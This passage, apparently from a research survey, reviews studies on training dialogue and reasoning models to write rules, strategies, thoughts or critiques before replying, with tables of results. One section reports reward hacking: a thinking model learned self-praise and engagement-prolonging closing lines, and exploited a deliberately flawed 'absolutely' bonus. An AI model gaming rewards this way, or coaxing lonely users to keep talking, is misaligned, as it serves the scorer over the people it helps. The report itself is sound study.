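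The model that supplied the feedback was also the judge. This should have favoured the models trained on that feedback, which makes the result more convincing. Sharma and colleagues say AI feedback may still help when some of the sampled answers are good enough to learn from.

A counselling team could make the same mistake by training one model on the helpers' original messages and another on goal texts followed by expert-corrected GPT-4 replies. The second model would probably write better replies even if it learned nothing from the goals. To help separate the effect of explanations from that of better replies, the team could train four models, using replies from a weaker and a stronger teacher, each with and without explanations. If explanations themselves help, they should help with both teachers. If only the stronger teacher's explanations help, their quality or the knowledge in them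 probably matters.

Using the same teacher for both versions is more reliable than using two teachers of similar reputation. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) had eleven teachers write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's set. The results varied considerably depending on which teacher was paired with which student.

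*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) used one teacher to write both versions of the training data, with its reasoning mode on for one and off for the other. A teacher that reasons first may also reach a better final answer, so the format isn't quite the only thing that varies, although the paper describes it that way. A third version could separate the two effects by keeping the answer the teacher wrote after reasoning but deleting the reasoning. Comparing it with the full version would show what the student gains from the explanation, and comparing it with the direct-answer version would show what the teacher gained by reasoning.

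Boizard and colleagues also count the computation each model uses in training and operation. Their reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long as the direct ones, and the same amount of computation could train and run a larger answer-only model. Even in the short counselling record, the reply is only 22 of the 60 words, so an answer-only model would need about 2.7 times as many records, or 2.7 times as many passes through the same records, to train on the same amount of text. A careful study would try both, because more records add new conversations while more passes make memorising more likely.

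### Filters and judges

Filtering explanations changes which examples a model trains on. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a rationale up to ten times per question and kept only rationales that led to the correct answer. This removes the questions GPT-3.5 can't answer, which probably include the hardest and the mislabelled ones. An answer-only model trained on the unfiltered set therefore gets noisier data. Filtering can also disadvantage the explanation-first model, as when Magister and colleagues' filter left theirs with fewer examples. Dropping the same examples from both training sets would fix both problems.

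The experiment should also test its judges for bias, because AI judges can favor an answer for its formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so a neutral judge would score zero. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time on average, while the four high-scoring judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

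Length had a less consistent effect. Three judges preferred answers expanded to nearly three times their original length, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so a team using a newer judge should repeat this check.

Boizard and colleagues had their judges extract the final answer, ignore the reasoning and compare the answer with a reference. In counselling, judges could read the alternative response without the goal text, but they couldn't compare it with a reference because there is no single correct reply. If the explanation-first model has learned to write longer replies, hiding the explanation isn't enough, so the team should also compare replies of similar length.

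### How good the explanations have to be

Take again the invented student that writes a good reply 90 percent of the time after a good explanation and 40 percent of the time after a bad one, but suppose now that 70 percent of its replies are good when it answers directly. If g is the share of its explanations that are good, explaining first produces good replies at a rate of

0.9g + 0.4(1 − g) = 0.4 + 0.5g

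This is higher than 0.7 only when g is above 0.6. A student that writes good explanations in 80 percent of conversations would write good replies 80 percent of the time, so explaining first would help. If only half of its explanations were good, the rate would be 65 percent, and the student would do better to answer directly.

The break-even share is (d − b)/(a − b), where a is the success rate after a good explanation, b the rate after a bad one and d the rate for direct answers. It is lower for a student that can recover from a bad explanation. If b were 60 percent instead of 40, the break-even share would fall to just over a third of conversations. But an explanation may have to get both the goal and the critique right. If the student gets each right 75 percent of the time, independently, it gets both right in only 56 percent of conversations, which is below the break-even share when b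 is 40 percent.

A test with human-written explanations can't show whether the student meets this threshold, because the student never has to write its own.

To estimate the two success rates, the experiment can give the student both a good and a bad explanation for each conversation, on separate runs, and compare the two replies. This is fairer than sorting the student's own outputs by the quality of their explanations, which would probably exaggerate the harm from bad ones. Bad explanations are likely to be most common in difficult conversations, where a direct reply would often fail too.

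## Do dialogue models reply better when they first write a rule, a strategy or a line of thought?

Chatbots at the start of the 2020s tended to agree with whatever a user said, even when the user described something cruel or dangerous. In an early and direct test of whether writing a rule first improves a dialogue model's replies, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, collected 58,000 conversations to teach models to object politely. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, played a speaker with a bad idea. Crowd workers then chose or wrote a rule of thumb that applied to the remark and used it to write a reply. In one conversation, the speaker plans to set off a fire alarm as a prank. The rule is that it's wrong to do this when there's no fire, and the reply calls the prank mean and advises the speaker to forget it.

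Because the workers settled on the rule first, it could shape what they wrote, unlike an explanation added afterwards.

### A rule of thumb before the reply

Kim and colleagues trained two versions of a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters. One learned to write the rule before the reply, and the other learned the same replies without the rules. They also trained both versions on six collections of ordinary chat without rules. Crowd workers compared the two versions' replies in 400 test conversations and could declare a tie.

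| Which reply is better? | Rule first (%) | Tie (%) | Reply only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29.6 | 48.3 | 21.9 |
| Encourages good behaviour | 17.1 | 69.8 | 12.9 |
| Engaged with the speaker | 16.4 | 70.7 | 12.7 |
| Coherent | 15.6 | 71.6 | 12.7 |
| Respectful | 9.7 | 79.3 | 10.9 |

The rule-first version won 57 percent of the overall verdicts, excluding ties. With ties included, it led by 7.7 points, which is about two standard errors if each conversation counts once, so the benefit is probably real but small. It also beat GPT-3, which had only a prompt telling it to continue the conversation, by 75.2 to 10.7 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute that gap to the training conversations, which GPT-3 had never seen. The model seems to have learned mostly from the example replies and a little from the rules.

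The team also measured how many words each version's replies shared with the crowd workers' replies. The score was 30.30 for the reply-only version, 31.13 for the rule-first version using its own rules, and 32.78 when the model received the workers' rules. The model's own rules produced about a third of the gain that the workers' rules did. The model's rules may be worse, which would explain some of the gap. But each worker wrote the reply to fit the rule, so supplying that rule also reveals part of the reply.

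On ordinary chat, where the training called for no rule, the two versions scored almost the same. On a collection of empathetic conversations, for example, the word-overlap scores were 18.54 and 18.47. Learning to write rules about bad behaviour didn't improve the model's conversation in general.

The results on toxic Reddit posts are harder to interpret. According to automatic classifiers, the rule-first version disagreed with 38.7 percent of the posts, compared with 14.8 percent for the reply-only version. The classifiers also flagged 19.3 percent of the rule-first version's outputs as offensive, compared with 6.0 percent for the reply-only version. Based on a word list, 13.3 percent of the rule-first outputs contained toxic phrases, compared with 4.7 percent of the reply-only outputs.

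Kim and colleagues think the classifiers mislabelled disagreement as offence. A reply that objects to comparing a group of people to animals has to mention the insult, and classifiers often handle negation badly. The team found negation words in 88 percent of the rule-first outputs and 72 percent of the others, which supports this explanation.

That count fits the explanation but doesn't show how many of the flagged outputs a person would find offensive. Someone from the insulted group may also dislike seeing the insult repeated, even in a denial. It's also unclear whether the classifiers were run on the rule as well as the reply, since the team mentions both in its explanation. If they were, some of the offensive wording may be in text that a chatbot could hide.

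A further experiment put rules into GPT-3's prompt, with instructions to explain them gently. The rules came from Canary, a smaller model trained on the same conversations. Judges preferred the guided replies to GPT-3's unguided ones by two or three to one, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. They also preferred replies guided by Canary's rules to replies guided by irrelevant or random ones, by 55.7 to 28.4 percent. So the content of a rule affects how well a model replies when it is instructed to follow that rule.

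GPT-3 gained more from rules than the 2.7-billion-parameter model did. One likely reason is that the smaller model had already learned to object politely from thousands of example replies. An explanation adds less when the training replies already show the behaviour it describes.

### A strategy in a single token

The supporters in ESConv, the collection behind the counselling-feedback model, also chose a strategy before writing each message. The eight options included asking a question, reflecting feelings and making a suggestion. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, tests whether models benefit from doing the same. The strategy is a single token placed before the reply, so it's about the shortest goal explanation possible. One token adds very little computation, so extra computation is unlikely to explain any gain.

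The main tests compared three versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million parameters, on a measure of shared words and word pairs. The version that only wrote replies scored 5.45, and the one that predicted a strategy before replying scored 5.35. The third version, which was given the strategy the human supporter had chosen, scored 6.31. On this measure, being given the supporter's strategy helped, but predicting one did not.

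Human judgement gave a different result. In 100 trials, people chatted with both the reply-only and the strategy-first version, without knowing in advance which would come first. They preferred the strategy-first version's support in 51 percent of trials and the reply-only version's in 34 percent, and 15 percent were ties. This overall difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference in comforting, 54 to 34 percent, was significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the difference in helpful suggestions, 47 to 39 percent, was not significant at either level.

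The two measures probably give different results because the overlap score penalises good replies that differ from the human supporter's. The word-overlap scores for Kim and colleagues' rules have the same limitation.

In another comparison, the control version picked its strategies at random, in the same proportions as the human supporters used them. People preferred the version that predicted its strategies by 56 to 36 percent, so having a strategy token wasn't enough, and the strategy had to suit the moment. As with the rules of thumb, training on the conversations made the largest difference. The strategy-first model beat a BlenderBot that had never trained on ESConv by 73 to 20 percent.

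### Facts and skills as guidance

In *Think Before You Speak*, Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) trained a model to state background knowledge before replying. When a speaker wants to buy flowers for his wife, the model first writes that a rose is a type of flower and then suggests red roses. The training facts came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. A program searched it for facts that linked a word in one message to a word in the next, so the choice of each fact depended on the reply.

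The team used DialoGPT-medium, which has 345 million parameters. The reply-only version trained on all 159,000 examples, while the program found linking facts for only 57,000. The knowledge-first version still did better. Three judges voted on each of 300 test dialogues and could answer "not sure". They found the knowledge-first replies significantly more informative, more specific and more in line with common sense, and about equal in grammar, coherence and engagement. In a separate test with scores out of ten, the knowledge-first version averaged 7.3 and the reply-only version 5.9, although the judges agreed less with one another.

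The model did use the facts it wrote. Judges saw the fact reflected in the reply about 77 percent of the time, and replacing the facts with ones from another dialogue significantly lowered quality on four of the six measures. But relying on these facts can also lead to irrelevant replies. In one conversation, a hunter says that something moved in the woods and he grabbed his gun. The model writes that "move is related to change" and then asks, "Did you change your mind?" The fact is true and the reply follows from it, but neither is relevant to what the hunter said.

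Zhou and colleagues got better replies from a single model that wrote both the facts and the replies than from two models that split the work, even though the two-model system's facts were relevant more often (about 90 percent, compared with 86 percent). Learning to predict relevant facts may have directly improved the single model's replies, which would fit the idea that explanations help by providing a richer training signal.

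*Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) compared reasoning explicitly about background inferences with using the same inferences implicitly. Human judges found replies more engaging and more specific when the model reasoned explicitly, with little difference in how natural they were. The study also tested DOCTOR, a 2023 system trained on a larger model's chains of thought about dialogue. Judges leaned towards the study's own inferences over DOCTOR's even when the model used them implicitly, so choosing good inferences seems to matter as well as writing them out.

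In *THANOS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to write the explanations. GPT-4 first read about 100,000 conversations, each with the reply that came next, then explained why the reply was suitable and named the skill it showed, such as empathy or active listening. The team then trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such explanations without seeing the reply. Another model receives the explanation in its prompt and writes the reply. Because this replying model never trains on explanations, the experiment shows the value of guidance but can't show the value of explanation-first training.

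In 70 everyday dialogues, people chose between replies written with and without this guidance, and could not declare a tie. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the replies, people preferred the guided ones overall in 41 of the 70 dialogues (58.6 percent). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The guided replies won much more clearly on naturalness, at 71.4 percent, but on specificity they won only 45.7 percent of the time.

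Guidance thus improved different qualities in 2021 and 2024, and explanations seem to help most with whatever the replying model does badly. Zhou and colleagues' small model tended to reply vaguely, and facts made its replies more specific. Lee and colleagues point out that by 2024 developers had trained models heavily to give informative answers, so there was less to gain in specificity and more in social ease.

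### Thoughts selected by the replies they lead to

In all of these systems, someone decided in advance whether a useful explanation should contain a rule, a strategy or a fact. In later work, training determined the content instead. The model writes free-form thoughts before replying, a judge scores only the reply, and training makes the thoughts that led to high-scoring replies more likely.

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), from a group at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that already followed instructions well. Each round of training had three steps:

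1. Prompt the model to write its thoughts and then a reply, and sample eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions.
2. Have a judge model score the replies without seeing the thoughts.
3. Use DPO to make the whole output with the best reply more likely and the whole output with the worst reply less likely.

The counselling-feedback model learned in much the same way. But the Meta-led team also used the same judge, instructions and loss to train a version that replied directly, so comparing that team's two versions can show what the thoughts contributed.

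The table gives results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Each figure is the length-adjusted percentage of replies that GPT-4 preferred to a reference reply. Ties are not counted separately. For these thoughts, the model was prompted to draft a reply and evaluate it before writing the final one.

| Rounds of training | Direct reply | Thoughts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
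| 2 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

At first, thinking made the replies considerably worse. The thinking version moved ahead only after two rounds of training. The paper reports an advantage of 4.1 points, comparing each version at its best round, which was the third for thinking and the fourth for direct replies. After four rounds each, the difference was 2.4 points and the direct version was still improving. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the best scores were 37.3 for the thinking version and 33.0 for the direct version. The evidence favours thinking, but the size of the benefit depends on when training stops.

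The early loss fits the idea of a break-even share. An untrained model's thoughts may mislead it too often, and rewarding good replies gradually removes the unhelpful thoughts. The thoughts also became 30 percent shorter with the prompt that asked for a draft and 61 percent shorter with a more general prompt.

GPT-4 also compared the two versions' replies across 20 kinds of request. Thinking brought large gains in marketing, health and translation, where few people would expect step-by-step reasoning to help. Both versions became less accurate on school mathematics problems during training, and the thinking version declined more. Only 2.2 percent of the training instructions were mathematical, and the judge didn't check answers against a key.

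### Copied thoughts and rewarded thoughts

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested both kinds of training in sequence. In the first stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and a reply for about 6,000 prompts. For each starting model, the team trained one version on the plans and replies and another on the same replies without the plans. This stage is ordinary explanation-first training, with an answer-only model for comparison.

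In the second stage, each version sampled eight outputs for each of about 7,500 real user requests. A reward model trained to predict human preferences scored only the reply in each output. Training then made outputs whose replies scored above average more likely. The figures below are averages over three chat benchmarks. They aren't percentages, because one benchmark, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100 and counts a tie as zero.

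| Starting model | Copying, reply only | Copying, plan first | After reward, reply only | After reward, thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Training on plans copied from Gemini improved all four models' scores by 0.9 to 6.8 points. Gemini had planned the replies in both training sets, so the gap measures only what the student gained from learning to write a plan itself. This is good evidence that explanation-first training can improve open-ended replies.

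However, copying replies alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 23.1, before any of this training, to 17.1. Adding the plans recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The model's makers had already trained it extensively to chat, and training it on 6,000 of another model's replies apparently hurt more than it helped.

Reward training raised scores by 15 to 25 points even in models that never wrote thoughts. Writing thoughts added another 3.3 to 8.2 points, so the explanation again contributed less than the rest of the training.

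The models also didn't need to copy a teacher's plans. When the team gave reward training directly to the two base models, which had no earlier instruction training, the thinking versions led by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. Some form of training still seems necessary. When the researchers only prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan first, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. Wei and colleagues had found that prompting very large models to reason helped them with arithmetic, but size alone didn't make such prompting work for chat.

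The replies seem to depend on the thoughts. One trained Llama normally wrote about 260 tokens of thought and averaged 35.4 on the chat benchmarks. When the researchers cut its thoughts off before 128 tokens, the score dropped to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the matching model that wrote no thoughts. Making it write more than 512 tokens raised the score to 37.5. But no control replaced the thoughts with blank text, so extra computation could account for some of the difference.

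The thinking models did worse on some tasks. After reward training, the thinking version of the base Llama scored 80.9 for creative writing, compared with 84.2 for the version without thoughts. On a test of following exact instructions, such as avoiding commas, the thinking version of Llama-Instruct scored 57.1, compared with 61.2 without thoughts.

### Whether the judges can be trusted

Other language models, mainly versions of GPT-4, judged most of these chat results, so the judges' biases could explain some of the gain. Reply length probably doesn't explain it, because two of the three benchmarks adjust for length or style, and during reward training the replies grew by about the same amount with thinking (170 words) as without it (166). The thinking version also added fewer bullet points.

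The thinking model did pick up other habits that might please a judge. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the rate of self-praise in replies, such as announcing a comprehensive answer, rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. The rate of closing lines that tried to prompt another message rose by 23 and 18 points, respectively. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately added a flaw to the reward, a bonus for using the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96 percent of the thinking model's outputs and 19 percent of the non-thinking model's, though the non-thinking model caught up by step 100. Thinking apparently helped the model find what earned a reward, whether or not it was good for the user. In a support service, a habit of prompting for one more message could keep a lonely person talking to the software even when this doesn't help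 them.

In a blind human ranking on 50 requests, the thinking version of Llama beat the version without thoughts 62 to 38 percent, or 31 wins to 19, with no ties in the reported figures. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The result agrees with the automatic judges, but the sample is too small to confirm their findings.

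The researchers also tried rewarding the thoughts along with the reply, and the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. This is a reason to score only the reply in a chatbot that hides its thoughts. In a tool for training counsellors, the explanations would need a separate check, because scoring only the reply does not directly train the model to explain accurately or clearly.

### From general chat to emotional support

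The tasks behind these results include planning meals, outlining essays and writing threads of tweets. In their thoughts, the trained models list the requirements, group related ideas and revise the plan, which suits requests with many parts. A reply to the man whose brother has stopped calling might be two sentences long. The hard part is judging what he needs at that moment, and a checklist may not help much with that. The ESConv trial tested this kind of judgement more directly, though with a far smaller model.

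Research on emotional support has mostly kept the ESConv design. According to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), most later systems predict one strategy per turn and then write a reply to match, while some recent ones add chain-of-thought reasoning about the seeker's emotions and the support to offer. One label per turn is restrictive because a good reply may need two strategies. The better reply in the invented counselling record, for example, reflects the man's worry and then asks an open question. A goal explanation in ordinary words can specify both.

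Developers also use written reasoning for role-play. *DemMA* (2026) describes a model that plays a person with dementia. The model's training text for each turn includes an analysis of what the caregiver wants, what the patient can remember and how the patient feels. The analysis is based on the finished line and action, so it is written in hindsight, like GPT-4's explanations in *THANOS*.

Reward training could avoid this problem because the model writes every thought itself, without seeing a finished reply. But it would need a good judge of support. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, their thinking Llama's chat average fell from 35.4 to 14.8. It still beat the version without thoughts, which scored 8.8, but both did much worse than before.

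Suitable training data for such a judge are also scarce. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a survey of emotional-support systems, concludes that ESConv doesn't capture real-world situations or the full range of counselling strategies. A reward model trained only on its chats could teach a dialogue model to reason towards replies like those of briefly trained crowd workers.

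## Does a critique lead to a better reply?

A rule or strategy written before a reply states what the reply should do, while a critique is written about a draft and can object to particular words in it. In the invented counselling record, for example, a critique can object to the helper's advice to drive over and ask the brother.

Developers train models with critiques in three main ways:

| Use of the critique | What the model reads in training | What it learns to write | What it writes at use |
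|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then revise | The message | A draft, a critique and a revised reply | All three |
| Read in training only | The message, a draft and a critique | A revised reply | A reply |
| Critique as the whole target | The message and a draft | A critique | A reply |

In critique-then-revise, the model critiques its draft when answering a user, so it can use the critique as it revises. In the other two designs, the model has only the user's message when it answers, so critiques can help only by changing its parameters during training. Most tests of critique-then-revise use chat, while most tests of the other two designs use mathematics.

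### Critiques that improve the training data

The AI company Anthropic used critiques to produce training examples for a chatbot that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful:

1. Give the model a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and sample a reply.
2. Ask it to critique the reply according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
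3. Ask it to rewrite the reply in light of the critique. Repeat the critique and the rewrite until there are four revisions.
4. Fine-tune a fresh model on the prompts and revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised reply advises against it. The training target contains only the revised reply, so critiques can improve the finished chatbot only by improving the replies it learns from.

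To test whether critiques improve revisions, the team also asked for revisions without a critique. A model trained on human judgements of harmlessness then scored both kinds of revision. Critiques raised the scores for smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones.

Chain-of-thought prompting had shown the reverse pattern, helping only very large models. Large models may not need a critique because the revision request already tells them to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. A small model may need to describe the fault before it can follow that instruction.

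Bai and colleagues read critiques written by their 52-billion-parameter model and found that many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first replies, so a good revision doesn't show that the critique was right. The team kept the critiques in its method partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

The test compared revisions, not chatbots trained on them, and it measured only harmlessness. Scores for helpfulness fell as the model made more revisions.

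*System-Level Natural Language Feedback* (2023) used criticism from people who had chatted with systems such as BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that searches the internet before replying. The researchers grouped similar comments and turned them into general criteria. For search queries, the criteria were to rephrase the user's question, be specific, use common words and be concise. GPT-3.5 then rewrote poor queries to follow these criteria, and the researchers trained the chatbot's query generator on the rewritten queries.

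A classifier trained on users' ratings labeled 29.0 percent of the new generator's test queries satisfactory, compared with 12.9 percent for a generator trained only on queries that users had liked. But the new generator had more training data, and the same classifier was apparently used to choose which rewrites to keep.

The classifier accepted 61.5 percent of GPT-3.5's query rewrites when the prompt contained no criteria and 62.7 percent when it contained all four, so most of the benefit probably came from the rewriting rather than the criteria. For the chatbot's replies, the study reports that rewrites were better grounded in the search results when people wrote the feedback than when GPT-3.5 did.

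### Learning to revise from 1,000 critiques

*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri et al., 2023) tests more directly whether critiques improve replies in chat. Annotators scored 1,000 replies, wrote a critique of each one's strengths and weaknesses, and revised it, making only the changes the critique called for. People had written about a quarter of the original replies, and fairly weak models had written the rest.

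The team used the same revised replies to train a model in three ways. One version learned to write only the revised reply, another to write a draft first, and the third to write a draft and a critique first. Human judges and GPT-4 compared their final replies to 486 prompts. The table gives the first version's win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Human judges (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
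|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision, against revised reply only | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| Draft, critique and revision, against revised reply only | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Draft, critique and revision, against draft and revision | 54.0 | 56.9 |

The last comparison tests the effect of adding a critique, which looks less beneficial than writing a draft and revising it. If each prompt counts once and ties are ignored, human raters' preference for replies written with a critique is a little under two standard errors above an even split, and GPT-4's is about three. This supports using critiques in chat. But a critique also gives the model more text to write before its final reply, and the team didn't try blank or mismatched critiques, so it's unclear whether the benefit comes from the critiques' content or from the extra computation.

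The paper's best-known result is less informative about critiques. The team trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model with 40 billion parameters, on the 1,000 records and had it critique and revise ChatGPT's replies to 80 questions. The revisions had a win rate of 56.6 percent when GPT-4 judged them and 58.2 percent when humans did. After five rounds of revision, the win rate judged by GPT-4 was 65.9 percent. A weaker model could apparently improve a stronger model's replies, but the team didn't test revision without a critique, so it is unknown how much the critiques contributed.

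The revisions did poorly on mathematics, code, numerical estimates and writing tasks. When they lost, it was usually because they were less detailed or no longer had formatting such as bullet points. Jin and colleagues point out that some users would prefer a shorter reply, for example in casual chat or from a voice assistant.

Larger models also revised better. After training on 800 records, a 40-billion-parameter model produced revisions that beat its starting model's original replies in 81.6 percent of comparisons. For a 6-billion-parameter model, compared with its own starting model, the figure was 65.0 percent. Bai and colleagues saw a different pattern in *Constitutional AI*, but they measured how much the critique added to a revision, while Jin and colleagues measured how much critiquing and revising together improved a reply.

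Jin and colleagues used 551 deliberately flawed replies to test whether the Falcon model was weaker at critiquing or at revising. ChatGPT rated how well the model's critiques identified the known flaws, and separately how well its revisions followed a critique supplied to it. Critiquing was the weaker step, averaging 3.2 out of five, while revisions averaged 4.9 when the supplied critique was detailed.

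The counselling-feedback model seemed to have the opposite problem, since its descriptions of goals were closer to the expert-corrected versions than its alternative responses were. Part of the contrast may be due to the measures used, because a revision can fix every fault a critique names and still differ from what an experienced counsellor would write.

### Training a model only to criticise

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, removed the revised answer from training. The model reads a question x and a draft answer d, which may be wrong, and learns to write a critique c of the draft. The loss is −log p(c | x, d). After training, the model receives only a question and answers it directly.

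The 50,000 examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational websites. About 65 percent of the collection is mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56 percent of the answers correct.

For comparison, the team trained the same models on three sets of 50,000 answers: the original answers, answers GPT-4o had approved, and answers GPT-4o had written. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

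| Model | Before training | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o's answers and its critiques, because the teacher and the questions are the same. Training on the critiques gave scores 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-Math still averaged 55.2 with critiques chosen to be about as long as ordinary training answers.

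A better teacher doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Qwen2.5-Math averaged 52.0 when trained on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than when trained on GPT-4o's answers. Wang and colleagues also inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about a fifth.

These results are strong evidence that critiques can be a useful training signal in mathematics. But the experiments included no critiques of unrelated answers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the critique fitting the answer. Training on answers also sometimes made models worse, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B, which makes the advantage of critiques larger.

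The team also had its models critique and refine their own answers at inference time. This consistently did worse than answering directly, because the models missed real errors and objected to correct work. Writing critiques was useful as training, but the critiques weren't reliable enough to guide revisions.

The study's one result on conversation comes from MT-Bench, a test of general chat. Qwen2.5-Math scored 4.79 out of ten before training, 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers and 6.49 after training on critiques. This is a large gain, given that the training data were mostly mathematical. However, Qwen2.5-Math is a specialised mathematics model that had never learned to chat well, and a model that already chats well could respond differently to the same training.

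### What critique-only training can damage

In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o critiques. The model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions about things like length and format, fell from 76.9 to 55.6 percent. Its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 48.3 to 44.2, while its coding score hardly changed.

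They attribute this to output-format drift, in which a model trained to write critiques starts to answer less reliably in the requested form. The two papers' results are compatible because Qwen2.5-Math scored only 26.6 percent on IFEval before Wang and colleagues trained it, so it had much less skill to lose. Its score rose to 33.5 percent after training.

The damage may also depend on what the critiques are about. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) included critique-only training among the comparison methods in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Their critiques concerned instruction-following tasks, and the IFEval score of Qwen-3-8B rose slightly, from 83.55 to 84.45. This kind of training can therefore cause drift but doesn't always. Drift would matter in the counselling tool because its output has a fixed format.

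### Reading critiques during training

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues proposed Critique-Guided Distillation, which keeps the critique but makes an answer the target:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher critiques that answer.
3. The teacher reads the critique and writes a corrected answer.
4. The student trains to produce the corrected answer after reading the question, its own answer and the critique.

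The training loss is −log p(y | x, d, c), where x is the question and y is the corrected answer. After training, the student receives only x, so it could perform poorly if it relied on critiques during training.

A critique did not appear to lead to a better reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.3 to 46.9 after training on 100,000 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher. Training on answers that the same teacher wrote directly gave 43.7, and training only on its critiques gave 41.5. The student's IFEval score stayed close to where it began, at 76.1 percent.

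The method beat direct answers by 3.2 points, but about two of those points come from AMC23, a small set of competition problems where each question is worth 2.5 points on that test. With a Qwen mathematics model and a different teacher, the method averaged 49.0. The paper reports an average of 46.9 for critique-only training with that teacher, but the five scores in that row average 42.2, so the method's lead was probably larger than the printed averages suggest.

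The team then removed the critiques from the student's input but kept the same corrected answers. Accuracy dropped, most on AMC23. The paper reports a relative drop of up to 114 percent. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this figure must be the full method's lead as a percentage of the lower score. The teacher had used critiques to write the corrected answers in both conditions, so the difference reflects what the student gained by reading the critiques.

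Another experiment varied the content of the critiques but kept the student answers and corrected answers the same. It used about 10,000 problems and three training runs for each condition.

| Critique in the student's input | MATH-500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | AIME24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| About an answer to another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

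The student did worse with critiques taken from other problems than with generic text, so it must have been using their content. Extra computation can't easily explain this, since no condition requires the student to write a critique. Relevant critiques beat generic text by only 1.5 points on MATH-500, which has by far the most problems of the three tests. The gap was 4.4 points on AIME24, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to little more than one problem.

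The full method also made answers much longer. On AIME24, the student's average answer grew from 477 words before training to 2,110 afterward, and the number of problems it solved rose from one to five. Some of that improvement may come from working through problems at greater length. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mainly cover tasks with clearly identifiable errors, and that open-ended tasks may need a different way of producing critiques.

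### Critiques while a chatbot practises

A fixed set of critiques becomes less relevant as a model improves and stops making the mistakes they describe. Huang and colleagues instead supply critiques during reward training, on replies that the model has just written. Their method, GOLF, works like this in chat:

1. The model writes eight replies to a request.
2. A much larger model compares each reply with one by GPT-4o, marks it as a pass or a fail, and writes a critique.
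3. The model reads its failed replies and their critiques together and writes improved replies.
4. If none of the original eight passed, a successful improved reply replaces one of the failures in the training group.

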